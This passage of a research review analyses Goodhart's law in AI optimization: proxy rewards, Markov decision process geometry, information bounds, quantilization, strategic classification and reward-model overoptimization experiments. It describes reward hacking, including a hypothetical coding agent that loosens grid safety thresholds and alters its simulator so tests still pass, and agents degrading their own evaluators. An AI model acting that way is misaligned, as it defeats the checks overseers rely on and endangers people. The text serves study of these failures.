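The circle is an arbitrary boundary, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) derive one from scarcity in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and the goal rises with every one of them, but the proxy depends on fewer than L. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it is used up, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. A robot changes the state step by step to raise the proxy as far as the resource allows.

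They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The system starts with 3 units of each of these and 6.4 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.8. As it shifts resources toward the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. The total then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality reach 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. It rises at first because the attributes in the proxy start out scarce and the omitted ones plentiful.

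If the robot settles at a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little more, spend the freed resource on a measured attribute, and raise the proxy.

That need not be a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss has no limit. Two conditions matter:

- For every goal level u, the feasible states that reach at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad.
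- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among feasible states worth at least u. Slightly lowering an omitted attribute frees some resource, which can be used to raise a measured attribute. The new state is feasible and scores higher, so it must be worth less than u. Any optimizer that eventually pushes the proxy to its upper limit must pass the first state's score, and from then on its states are worth less than u. Since u was arbitrary, the final loss can be arbitrarily large, provided the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.

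Leaving an attribute out of the proxy is not enough to lower the goal. If the goal is A + B, the constraint is A + B ≤ 10 and the proxy is A, then the robot can convert B into A forever and the goal stays at 10. The first condition fails because these trades never become worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this condition holds when the goal and the resource use are both sums over attributes, every attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and the goal gained per unit of resource shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows. Such diminishing returns are common, but the second condition is more restrictive. In the recommendation example, content diversity cannot fall below zero, so the loss has a limit.

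The theorem covers any optimization method, but it describes the end of the process and does not predict when the decline begins.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy values the measured attributes correctly, each gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in the goal, but the robot must protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for a person to replace the proxy at short intervals, each time including the attributes that currently add most to the goal per unit of resource. Each step then helps if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly relative to how fast the person reacts. Without the assumption about waste, the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The assumption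 about speed directly concerns optimization power, because a faster optimizer can leave the region where the current proxy is sound before anyone updates it.

### The geometry of policies

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the gains can reverse even when the proxy's only flaw is that it weights things wrongly. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent moves among a finite number of states and collects rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

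Any policy in such a process can be described by a list of numbers for how often, after discounting, it takes each action in each state. The expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards. A policy is therefore a point in space, and a reward function is a direction in which value increases at a constant rate. The possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. The mismatch between the proxy and the true reward is the angle θ between their directions, measured within the space that the polytope occupies.

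Suppose θ is 60°. From a point inside the polytope, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises the proxy fastest. Each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and cos 60° = 0.5 to the true reward. Any angle below 90° guarantees some initial gain in true reward.

Eventually the path hits a face and has to slide along it. In a two-dimensional example, the proxy points straight up and the true reward points up and to the right. If the path meets an edge that rises to the left at 30° above the horizontal, each unit along it adds 0.5 to the proxy but subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. If the edge rises to the right at the same slope, each unit adds 1 to the true reward, while the proxy's curve is the same as before.

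Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy rises less per unit of distance as steepest ascent continues. The path turns further from the proxy's direction at each new face, which increases the risk that it also turns against the true reward. They argue that this is why reversals become more likely under heavier optimization.

To measure how common reversals are, the researchers generated small grid worlds, trees and random processes with up to 512 states, and created proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. That share depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it is weak evidence of how often a real training run would reverse. But the results show that reversals can occur without specially constructed examples, and that the true reward is often at its highest when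 a wrong proxy is fully optimized.

The geometry also yields a stopping rule. If a step makes an angle α with the proxy, in the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of α + θ from the step. The step can lower the true reward only if that sum exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos α < sin θ. Since cos α is the proxy's gain per unit of distance (for a proxy vector of length 1), the trainer should stop when that gain falls below sin θ. With θ = 60° the threshold is 0.87, so in the example the trainer stops at the edge, where the gain drops to 0.5. With θ = 20° the threshold is 0.34, so training can continue.

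In the experiments, the rule prevented every reversal. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops at both the edge that rises to the right and the one that rises to the left. The rule also requires an upper bound on the angle θ, and a trainer who underestimates θ may do as badly as one who never stops.

Optimizing a proxy can fail badly even when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward R for reaching its final goal, then must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A waypoint on the route is useful only because it leads to the goal. Suppose a round trip takes 1,000 steps, and the proxy mistakenly assigns R/20 to each step at the waypoint. An agent that stays there averages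 R/20 per step, while one that keeps travelling to the goal averages little more than R/1,000, so the best policy under the proxy never reaches the goal. The slight error in the reward has this effect because the polytope is very long in one direction and very short in the other, since a policy can spend all its time at the waypoint but at most a thousandth of it at the goal.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

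A designer might avoid these failures by specifying the goal in more detail, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much detail a very capable agent would need. In their model, the designer fixes in advance a proxy reward that scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

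Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the goal, like the output of an untrained neural network. A robot that follows one will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An uninformed objective is an arbitrary reward function pursued by an agent that understands the environment perfectly. That agent would rearrange the world to maximize a meaningless score. They argue that an uninformed objective is typically far worse than an uninformed policy, and they call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V† set between the performance levels of the two.

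Their main theorem says that to keep the agent at or above V†, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) · [ V† log₂(V†/v) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − v)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. The true reward of any outcome lies between −1 and 1. The number v is the value that the best uninformed objective achieves, plus half its standard deviation. The number p measures attainability. For each outcome, it is the chance that an agent who aims for that outcome can bring it about, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be real, and p is the largest such chance.

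With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a thousand, the total is about 4,000 bits. A simplified case shows where the factor of 1,000 comes from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and all outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy without knowing which group that is, so the top-scoring outcome in every group must have an even chance of being safe. Raising that chance from one in a thousand to one in two takes about 4 bits per group.

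Even if p is one in a billion, this comes to only 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is feasible. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures because they assume safe outcomes are far rarer. In their example, a coding agent runs software for a company, and an outcome is the full future history of prompts, data and logs. Each history might take terabytes to describe, and the designer would need millions or billions of them as a contingency plan.

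This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they are, knowing that one history is bad gives no information about another that differs by a single character. Real preferences have much more structure. For example, most possible log files are gibberish, and one short rule excludes them all. The bracket in the formula also includes only the bits needed to reach some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to write one out.

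Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, but different cells are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a cell. They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, so a cell is about as hard to reach as any single outcome in it.

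That seems reasonable for narrow cells but not for broad ones. If a cell contains 1,000 outcomes and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the multiplier drops from 1,000 to 1.6. A huge number of different histories fit the description "the power stays on", and a capable agent could almost always bring about one of them. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how broadly judgements of safety generalize, which the theorems do not determine.

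The theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable tells us nothing about what people want. A later paper by the same researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives reasons to doubt this. People have already shaped the world to their liking, and human preferences evolved to fit it, as the need for oxygen fits the air. If states near the present one are easier to reach, the attainable outcomes do tell us something about what people want.

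The later paper also replaces the two baselines. It measures catastrophe on a scale that runs from the value of deploying no agent down to the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In its grid-world example, these values are 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half the value. Deploying no agent is a more natural reference point than a random policy, but the paper only defines the new measure and doesn't prove a new bound on information.

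The worry behind the theorem does not depend on the exact count. In another example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent manages an energy grid, and its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Since most outages come from protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but they argue that there are too many possible tricks to forbid in advance, and that only a competent agent would find them.

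If the proxy can't be good enough, the alternative is to limit the agent. One way is to use a policy that maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus its KL divergence from the uninformed policies, where λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0, the agent ignores the proxy. As λ begins to rise, the true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy value and true value across the uninformed policies. If the two are positively correlated, the first small increase in λ helps on average, even if later increases do harm.

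They prove that for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero do better than the best uninformed policy, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. If the budget is below the bound in the first theorem, full optimization ends in catastrophe, so an intermediate pressure beats both no optimization and full optimization. But the theorem gives no way to find that pressure, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny.

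### Quantilization

A Bayesian correction could in principle also handle extremal failure, if the prior assigned enough probability to hidden dangers in unfamiliar states. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone could trust a prior to account for the flaws in proposals that an optimizer has selected for scoring well under that same prior. The main alternative is to avoid unfamiliar options even when they score well.

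Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does this in a precise way. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the institute where Taylor worked, describes the method. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

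A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the expected value of any loss the proxy overlooks can rise by at most the same factor, which is 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. If one in 100,000 actions drawn from the base distribution causes a hidden loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 0.01 under that distribution and at most 1 for a 0.01-quantilizer. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee on losses achieves a higher expected proxy score. Because the cap applies to each action separately, it also prevents the failure that a KL penalty allows when rewards are heavy-tailed.

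In the bounded example, a quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 1% by proxy value achieves an expected goal value of about 2.1, about a fifth less than the 2.7 from a search that stops at exactly the right point. Unlike best-of-n, the quantilizer does not get worse when it has more candidates to rank.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trustworthy one would come from. They also worry that a designer who keeps lowering q will seem to get better and better performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions, because an agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to ten decisions in a row can make some sequences of actions up to ten billion times as likely as they are under the base distribution.

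It is also unclear whether a quantilizer would remain one. MIRI suggests that it will avoid handing its work to an unrestricted maximizer if that step is very unlikely under the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents. Both can be right, since MIRI's claim depends on which actions the base distribution includes.

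In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) finds that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action's true reward. Without that limit, the part of the true reward that the proxy misses can be terrible among the actions that score highest on the proxy and still look acceptable on average, because superb values elsewhere offset the terrible ones. Carey proves that pure imitation of the base distribution is then the only strategy with any guarantee.

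Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner on true reward in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. This supports quantilization as protection against a bad proxy, but is less evidence that it captures much of the benefit of a good one.

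### What puts the proxy's optimum far away

How well a proxy fits ordinary cases does not determine how soon it will fail. In the bounded example, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with almost any turning point. The expected goal peaks at around 100 draws if the circle has a radius of 3, about 10,000 if the radius is 5, and tens of trillions if it is 10, a number no one would ever reach by sampling. The designer needs to know how far the feasible region extends beyond the cases used to fit the proxy, and a sample of ordinary cases contains almost no information about that.

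The other models suggest that the optimum tends to be far from familiar states when the proxy has no ceiling and an optimizer can keep raising it by taking resources from a feature it omits. The same is true when an agent can accumulate an easily obtained, slightly overvalued thing without limit, as with the waypoint. A proxy that stops rewarding more of something can have its optimum among familiar states. For example, a more powerful optimizer neither helps nor harms a farmer who aims for eight bags of fertilizer rather than as many as possible.

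A more capable agent can also extend the boundary by reaching states that were previously impossible. A proxy that was safe for a weak agent to maximize may then have a new and much worse optimum, even though neither the proxy nor the goal has changed.

Distance makes a reversal possible but not certain. When the boundary slopes in a favorable direction, as with the edge that rises to the right, the goal keeps improving until the proxy reaches its optimum, so stopping early only loses value.

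## Models of intervention and of other agents: causal and adversarial failure

How far causal and adversarial failure can lower the goal depends on what the optimizer, or another agent, is able to do.

### Where the intervention enters

The three interventions that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish affect the goal differently as they grow stronger.

*Shared cause.* Suppose the goal is G = X + u and the metric is M = X + v, where u and v are independent noise. Raising X by 3 for everyone raises both G and M by 3, so raising X further keeps improving the goal as long as X still helps it. But if the intervention also gives everyone the same X, M differs between people only because of v, and selecting on M no longer improves the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skill, and their scores on two tests then probably correlate less than before.

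In the *intermediary* case, the goal affects the metric through something in between. For example, a student's knowledge determines their test answers, and those answers determine the score. Supplying answers raises the score but doesn't change the student's knowledge, no matter how many the teacher supplies.

*The metric itself.* A teacher who changes the grades raises them as far as the scale allows, again with no effect on knowledge.

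Supplying answers or changing grades does not make students know less. The harm comes because these activities use up teaching time and because teachers can no longer tell from grades who needs help. Causal failure alone therefore makes the goal level off, and the goal falls only if the intervention also removes something the goal depends on.

### More actions

How much is lost depends on which actions the optimizer can take. Suppose an hour of study adds 1 to a student's knowledge and 1 to the grade, while an hour with a tutor adds 1.4 to knowledge and 1.5 to the grade. A student who cares only about the grade gains 10 units of knowledge from ten hours of study, or 14 once a tutor is available. If the student then gets the password to the school's records, where an hour's work adds 20 to the grade, the student spends all ten hours there and gains no knowledge. Without the password, ten more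 hours would not have caused this failure.

A new action can't lower the best achievable grade, because the student can ignore it, but the student may choose it over an action that served the goal. This also limits the immunity of pure selection that *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes. Best-of-n sampling doesn't alter any candidate, but if the candidates are records of agents at work, the highest-scoring record may come from an agent that altered the score.

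Tools let AI agents take more actions. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that evaluators fall behind as agents gain tools, because tools interact. They assume that each of T tools adds at least one aspect of quality to check, and that a fixed share of the T(T − 1)/2 pairs of tools adds another. If each tool and each pair adds exactly one aspect, and evaluators can check five aspects per tool, they cover 50 of 55 aspects with ten tools but only 500 of 5,050 with a hundred.

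Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended result, grows without bound. Their main theorem doesn't establish this, because it shows that an agent neglects unmeasured aspects of a task but not that the neglect does more harm as the share of measured aspects shrinks. For example, an agent might give equal weight to its score and the designer's goal, in a task where all aspects matter equally and quality in each grows with the square root of effort. If each measured aspect earns a reward equal to its worth, the designer loses about 6% of the achievable value when a third of the aspects are measured, but only 0.5% when a hundredth are, because the agent then follows the designer's goal on almost every aspect. If the same total reward is concentrated on fewer aspects, the loss is 45% when a tenth are measured and 80% when a hundredth are. Giving an agent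 more tools is therefore most dangerous when strong rewards depend on a few checks. Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, agents go from gaming an evaluation to degrading the evaluation system.

### A regulator and an agent

Manheim and Garrabrant model adversarial failure with a regulator who uses the metric M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is noise. An agent who knows this metric selects first, using M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the agent's own goal.

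G_A · X is high when G_A and X are both large and positive, which the agent wants, or both large and negative, which it doesn't. The agent's metric, M_A, is high in both cases, and if X averages zero (a condition Manheim and Garrabrant omit), M_A has no correlation with G_A. But the regulator then rejects states with a low M_R, which removes most of the states with negative X and leaves the high-G_A states the agent wanted.

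The table shows whose power matters when all three quantities are independent and standard normal. It gives the approximate expected value of G_R among the states that pass both selections.

| States the agent lets through | Regulator requires M_R ≥ 2 | Regulator requires M_R ≥ 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Top 10% by M_A | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Top 1% by M_A | 0.7 | 1.8 |

A pickier agent makes the regulator worse off because it favours states where X is large, which adds noise to the regulator's metric. The regulator still does better by being pickier itself. The agent cannot push G_R below its ordinary average here, since X stays independent of G_R. The regulator fares worse in Garrabrant's original version, where the two goals compete for the same resources, so states that are good for the agent tend to be bad for the regulator.

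In a cobra effect, the regulator's reward adds M_R to the agent's existing goals. The agent then looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator ignored, perhaps because that cause had never varied. For example, nobody bred cobras before the bounty. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the normal cobra effect and distinguish it from a non-causal kind, in which the rewarded agent only searches harder and so selects for noise or reaches extreme states.

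### Ten hours of effort

Suppose an agent has 10 hours. An hour of real work adds 1 point to the proxy and 1 unit to the goal, while an hour of faking adds s points to the proxy and nothing to the goal. With e hours of real work, the score is

e + s(10 − e) = 10s + (1 − s)e.

If s is below 1, the score rises with e, so all ten hours go to real work, whereas none do if s is above 1. As s goes from 0.9 to 1.1, the goal falls from 10 to 0 while the score rises from 10 to 11, so anyone watching only the score would see a modest improvement.

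Doubling the payment per point doesn't change whether the agent fakes or does real work, because it doubles the return on both. Giving the agent twenty hours instead of ten would double the output of whichever activity it had already chosen. The choice depends only on how skilled the agent is at faking relative to real work.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, prove a general version. Suppose an agent can replace an hour of the desired activity with less than an hour of other activities without lowering any measured feature. With s = 1.25, for example, 48 minutes of faking replace an hour of work. The agent will then put no effort into the desired activity under any scoring rule that rewards higher features, whatever its time budget and even if additional effort raises the features by less and less.

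They also show how a second measure can help. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both a test score and a homework score, while an hour of cheating on either adds 3 points to that score alone. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If each counts for half, an hour of study is worth 2 points and an hour of either kind of cheating 1.5, so the student studies. Once each kind of cheating adds more than 4 points an hour, no weighting makes studying the better choice. The second measure has moved the point at which the student switches to cheating from s = 1 to s = 2, where s is again the return to faking relative to real work. By the same reasoning, n measures move it to s = n, provided that real work raises all of them equally and each trick raises only one. Altering the school's records breaks the second condition because it can raise every measure at once.

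### Separate and rising costs

The switch is sudden because an hour costs the agent the same however it is spent. Suppose instead that each activity becomes more tiring the longer it goes on, so that e hours of work cost e²/2 and f hours of faking cost f²/2. If each point pays w, the agent maximizes

w(e + sf) − e²/2 − f²/2.

With no limit on hours, the answer is e = w and f = ws. Skill at faking inflates the score but takes nothing away from real work. If the agent runs up against a ten-hour limit, real work is

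e = 5 + w(1 − s)/2,

or zero where this is negative. With w = 10, real work takes 5.5 hours at s = 0.9, 4.5 hours at s = 1.1 and none at s = 2. The goal now declines gradually with skill at faking.

Unlike in the first version, stronger incentives now matter. With s fixed at 1.5, the agent does 2 hours of real work at w = 2 and 4 hours at w = 4, when work and faking together fill the ten hours. As w rises further, faking replaces real work, which falls to 2.5 hours at w = 10 and to none at w = 20. The score rises throughout. Stronger incentives alone cause this overoptimization, but only if time is limited and an hour of faking raises the score more than an hour of real work. If s is below 1, a larger w never reduces real work.

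Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study the same contrast in employment contracts. In one of their models, a worker cares about total effort but not how it is split between tasks, and enjoys working up to a point. A building contractor on a fixed fee will therefore divide effort between speed and careful work as the homeowner asks. If the contract adds a bonus for speed, however small, the contractor puts all effort into speed, because nobody can measure care. They prove that when care is essential, the best linear contract has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

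The opposite can happen when tasks are complements, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as tasks where effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. A bonus for the measured task then increases effort on the unmeasured one too. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, schools have more reason to reward test scores.

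### Anticipating the response

A regulator who expects gaming can allow for it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people and a "Contestant" may then alter his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more to him than rejection, so he alters them only if that costs less than 2. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features.

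Their opening example concerns school admissions, where the number of books at home predicts success but parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the students who will succeed come from homes with more than 50 books, each extra book costs 0.1, and admission is worth 2 to a family. Families will then buy up to just under 20 books to get in, so a cutoff of 50 admits everyone who started above 30. If the school raises the cutoff to 70, it admits exactly those who started above 50 and makes no mistakes, even though families still buy books to qualify.

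If books become cheaper for everyone, the school can raise the cutoff again. That doesn't work when some families are better able to game the cutoff than others. If some pay half price, a cutoff of 70 admits those among them who started above 30, and no single cutoff separates strong students from weak ones. Even a perfect cutoff burdens families who started with between 50 and 70 books, because they must buy more to get what they already deserved. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) measures that burden by the effort qualified people actually spend.

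Hardt and colleagues prove that a raised cutoff of this kind is nearly optimal for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is the amount by which the new state's value exceeds the old state's. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that such costs seem unrealistic, because they make moving between any two states free in at least one direction. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues show that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

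They also tested their method on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and its information about their costs was somewhat wrong. But they computed the spammers' responses from an assumed cost function, so the test provides little evidence of how inventive real spammers would be.

### When gaming helps the goal

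Strategic classification assumes that a person's true quality never changes, so it treats every response to a decision rule as gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop that assumption. They count a response as improvement if it raises the quality that the rule is meant to predict. An employer who favours programmers with many open-source contributions will get better programmers if contributing builds skill, but not if skill merely leads people to contribute.

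Past records may fit both explanations equally well. Miller and colleagues prove that a reliable method for designing rules that cause improvement could also find the direction of cause and effect. One could test whether A causes B by using the method to look for a rule that raises B when people can change only A. Under a mild assumption, such a rule exists exactly when A causes B. A designer therefore needs causal knowledge, for example from experiments, and more data of the same kind may not provide it.

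Rewarding a mere symptom can still help. In another of their examples, study X raises ability Y, and ability raises contributions Z. The employer rewards only Z, which people can also inflate directly. Changing X and Z by amounts a and b costs

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), with C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1.

If the reward is w per unit of Z, the agent's best response changes study, and with it ability, by −wC₁₂. With C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1.25, ability rises by 0.75 per unit of w if study makes contributions easier (C₁₂ = −0.75) and falls by 0.75 if the two compete (C₁₂ = 0.75). The same proxy rises equally fast in both cases, so only the agent's costs determine whether stronger incentives help or harm.

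### Retraining and settling down

Institutions usually respond to gaming by updating their rules, and people then respond to the update. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this loop for any prediction that influences what it predicts. A model is *stable* if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it produces the same model.

In their simplest example, a forecaster predicts the lean of a coin, and the coin then leans further in the predicted direction. If the forecast is θ, the actual lean is μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own lean and ε is its sensitivity to the forecast. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and each new forecast matches the last observed lean, the forecasts run 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and settle at 0.25. A forecast of 0.33 would have a lower average error, because overstating the lean makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

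Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges whenever ε is less than γ/β, where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function and β limits how fast its slope can change. Above that limit, retraining may never converge. For example, if all drivers avoid whichever road is forecast to be jammed, the forecast can alternate between "jammed" and "clear" forever.

They also simulated loan applicants, using credit records of 18,357 people and letting each applicant alter three of ten features. The parameter ε measures how easily applicants can do this. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large, so the failure again came from applicants' greater ability to game the model. They assumed that altering the features had no effect on repayment, so a settled model made more reliable predictions without making borrowers more likely to repay.

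Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may predict much worse than the best one available. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model is close to the best one if the loss is strongly curved and changes only gradually with the data. Without such conditions, the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best, and retraining can converge to the worst model available, as examples in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) show. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that the end point can depend on where retraining starts.

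The convergence theorem also requires people to respond smoothly to small changes in the model. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts this assumption with modelling what each agent wants. The agent with ten hours violates the assumption, since a slight change in the points for faking can move all ten hours into or out of faking. A large population may still respond smoothly, because people differ in their skill at faking and only a few are close to switching at any moment. Copies of a single AI model would all switch together because they have the same skill.

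## Experiments that optimize harder against a fixed reward model

Models of selection show which mechanisms could reduce performance on the true goal, but not whether trained reward models behave that way. Testing this is expensive because it requires many human judgements at every level of optimization. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a second reward model in place of human judges.

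This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers to the same prompt, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. Because the gold model produced all the labels, its score is the true goal by construction. The gold score generally rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

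### Two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. They found both forms by trial. The best-of-n law then passed a genuine test, because they chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes.

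With a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-n law, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. The gain is still 1.16 at 60,000 samples, and it returns to zero only at d = 5, which is 25 nats or about 200 billion samples. With these constants, overoptimization by best-of-n is mild at any practical number of samples.

The best-of-n gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, whatever the constants. For reinforcement learning the factor is about 7.4, so the decline is more gradual, but training can reach that point in practice. The two methods look much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score instead of KL, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

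The value of b fell smoothly as the proxy's parameter count increased. Halving b from 0.2 to 0.1 in the example doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since proxies trained on fewer were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

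### Reading mechanisms into the constants

The square root of KL, d, is a natural scale here because the expected gain from best-of-n is nearly proportional to it when goal scores are normally distributed and the proxy is perfect. The gain is 1.30 standard deviations per unit of d for n = 16, 1.33 for n = 1,000 and 1.36 for n = 1,000,000. Adding independent normal noise to the proxy, with the same variance as the goal, multiplies each figure by 0.71, so the gain stays nearly proportional to d.

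The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues treat the difference between its slope and a as the amount of regressional error. Since normal noise cannot make the gold score fall, they attribute the downward term, b, mostly to extremal error. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers so long that more length no longer helps. On this reading, b is smaller for larger proxies because they are more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

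Causal error would look like regressional error in these curves. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may reward length, and selecting longer answers then does not improve quality. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to produce adversarial error and warn that the laws may break down for models that can.

This assignment of mechanisms is plausible, but it is an interpretation. No experiment in the paper removes one mechanism while keeping the others. Heavy-tailed noise can also bend the curve down, as in the Student's t example, where no option lies outside the proxy's normal range. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in two reward models, which is evidence against this explanation, but Gao's experiment used different models. A low value of *a* also does not distinguish noise from a false cause.

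*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that replaces human annotators with simulated ones, comes closer to a controlled test. It randomly flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the preference labels, trained a reward model on each set, and applied best-of-n sampling. Label noise accounted for most of the overoptimization, and 25% was the lowest of these rates that produced it.

Label noise can make overoptimization worse, but it is not necessary. Gao's labels contained no noise, and the gold score still fell. The effect of label noise also does not imply regressional error, because random errors in the labels do not become random errors in the scores. A trained reward model's errors are fixed, and noisy labels leave it with less information about the answers it has rarely seen.

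### Larger policies and fresh reward models

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Neither the KL at which the gold score peaked nor the gap between proxy and gold scores changed much with policy size, although one might expect a larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger policy also moved less far in KL for the same number of training steps.

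One tentative explanation is that this kind of training uses the reward to update the starting policy, much as Bayes' rule updates a prior. On this view, a larger policy provides a better prior rather than stronger optimization. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later experiments test a wider range of differences between policy and evaluator.

A developer can also collect new preference data during training and replace the reward model. If the total distance d is divided equally among k rounds, each with a new reward model, the reinforcement learning law gives a total gain of

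d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

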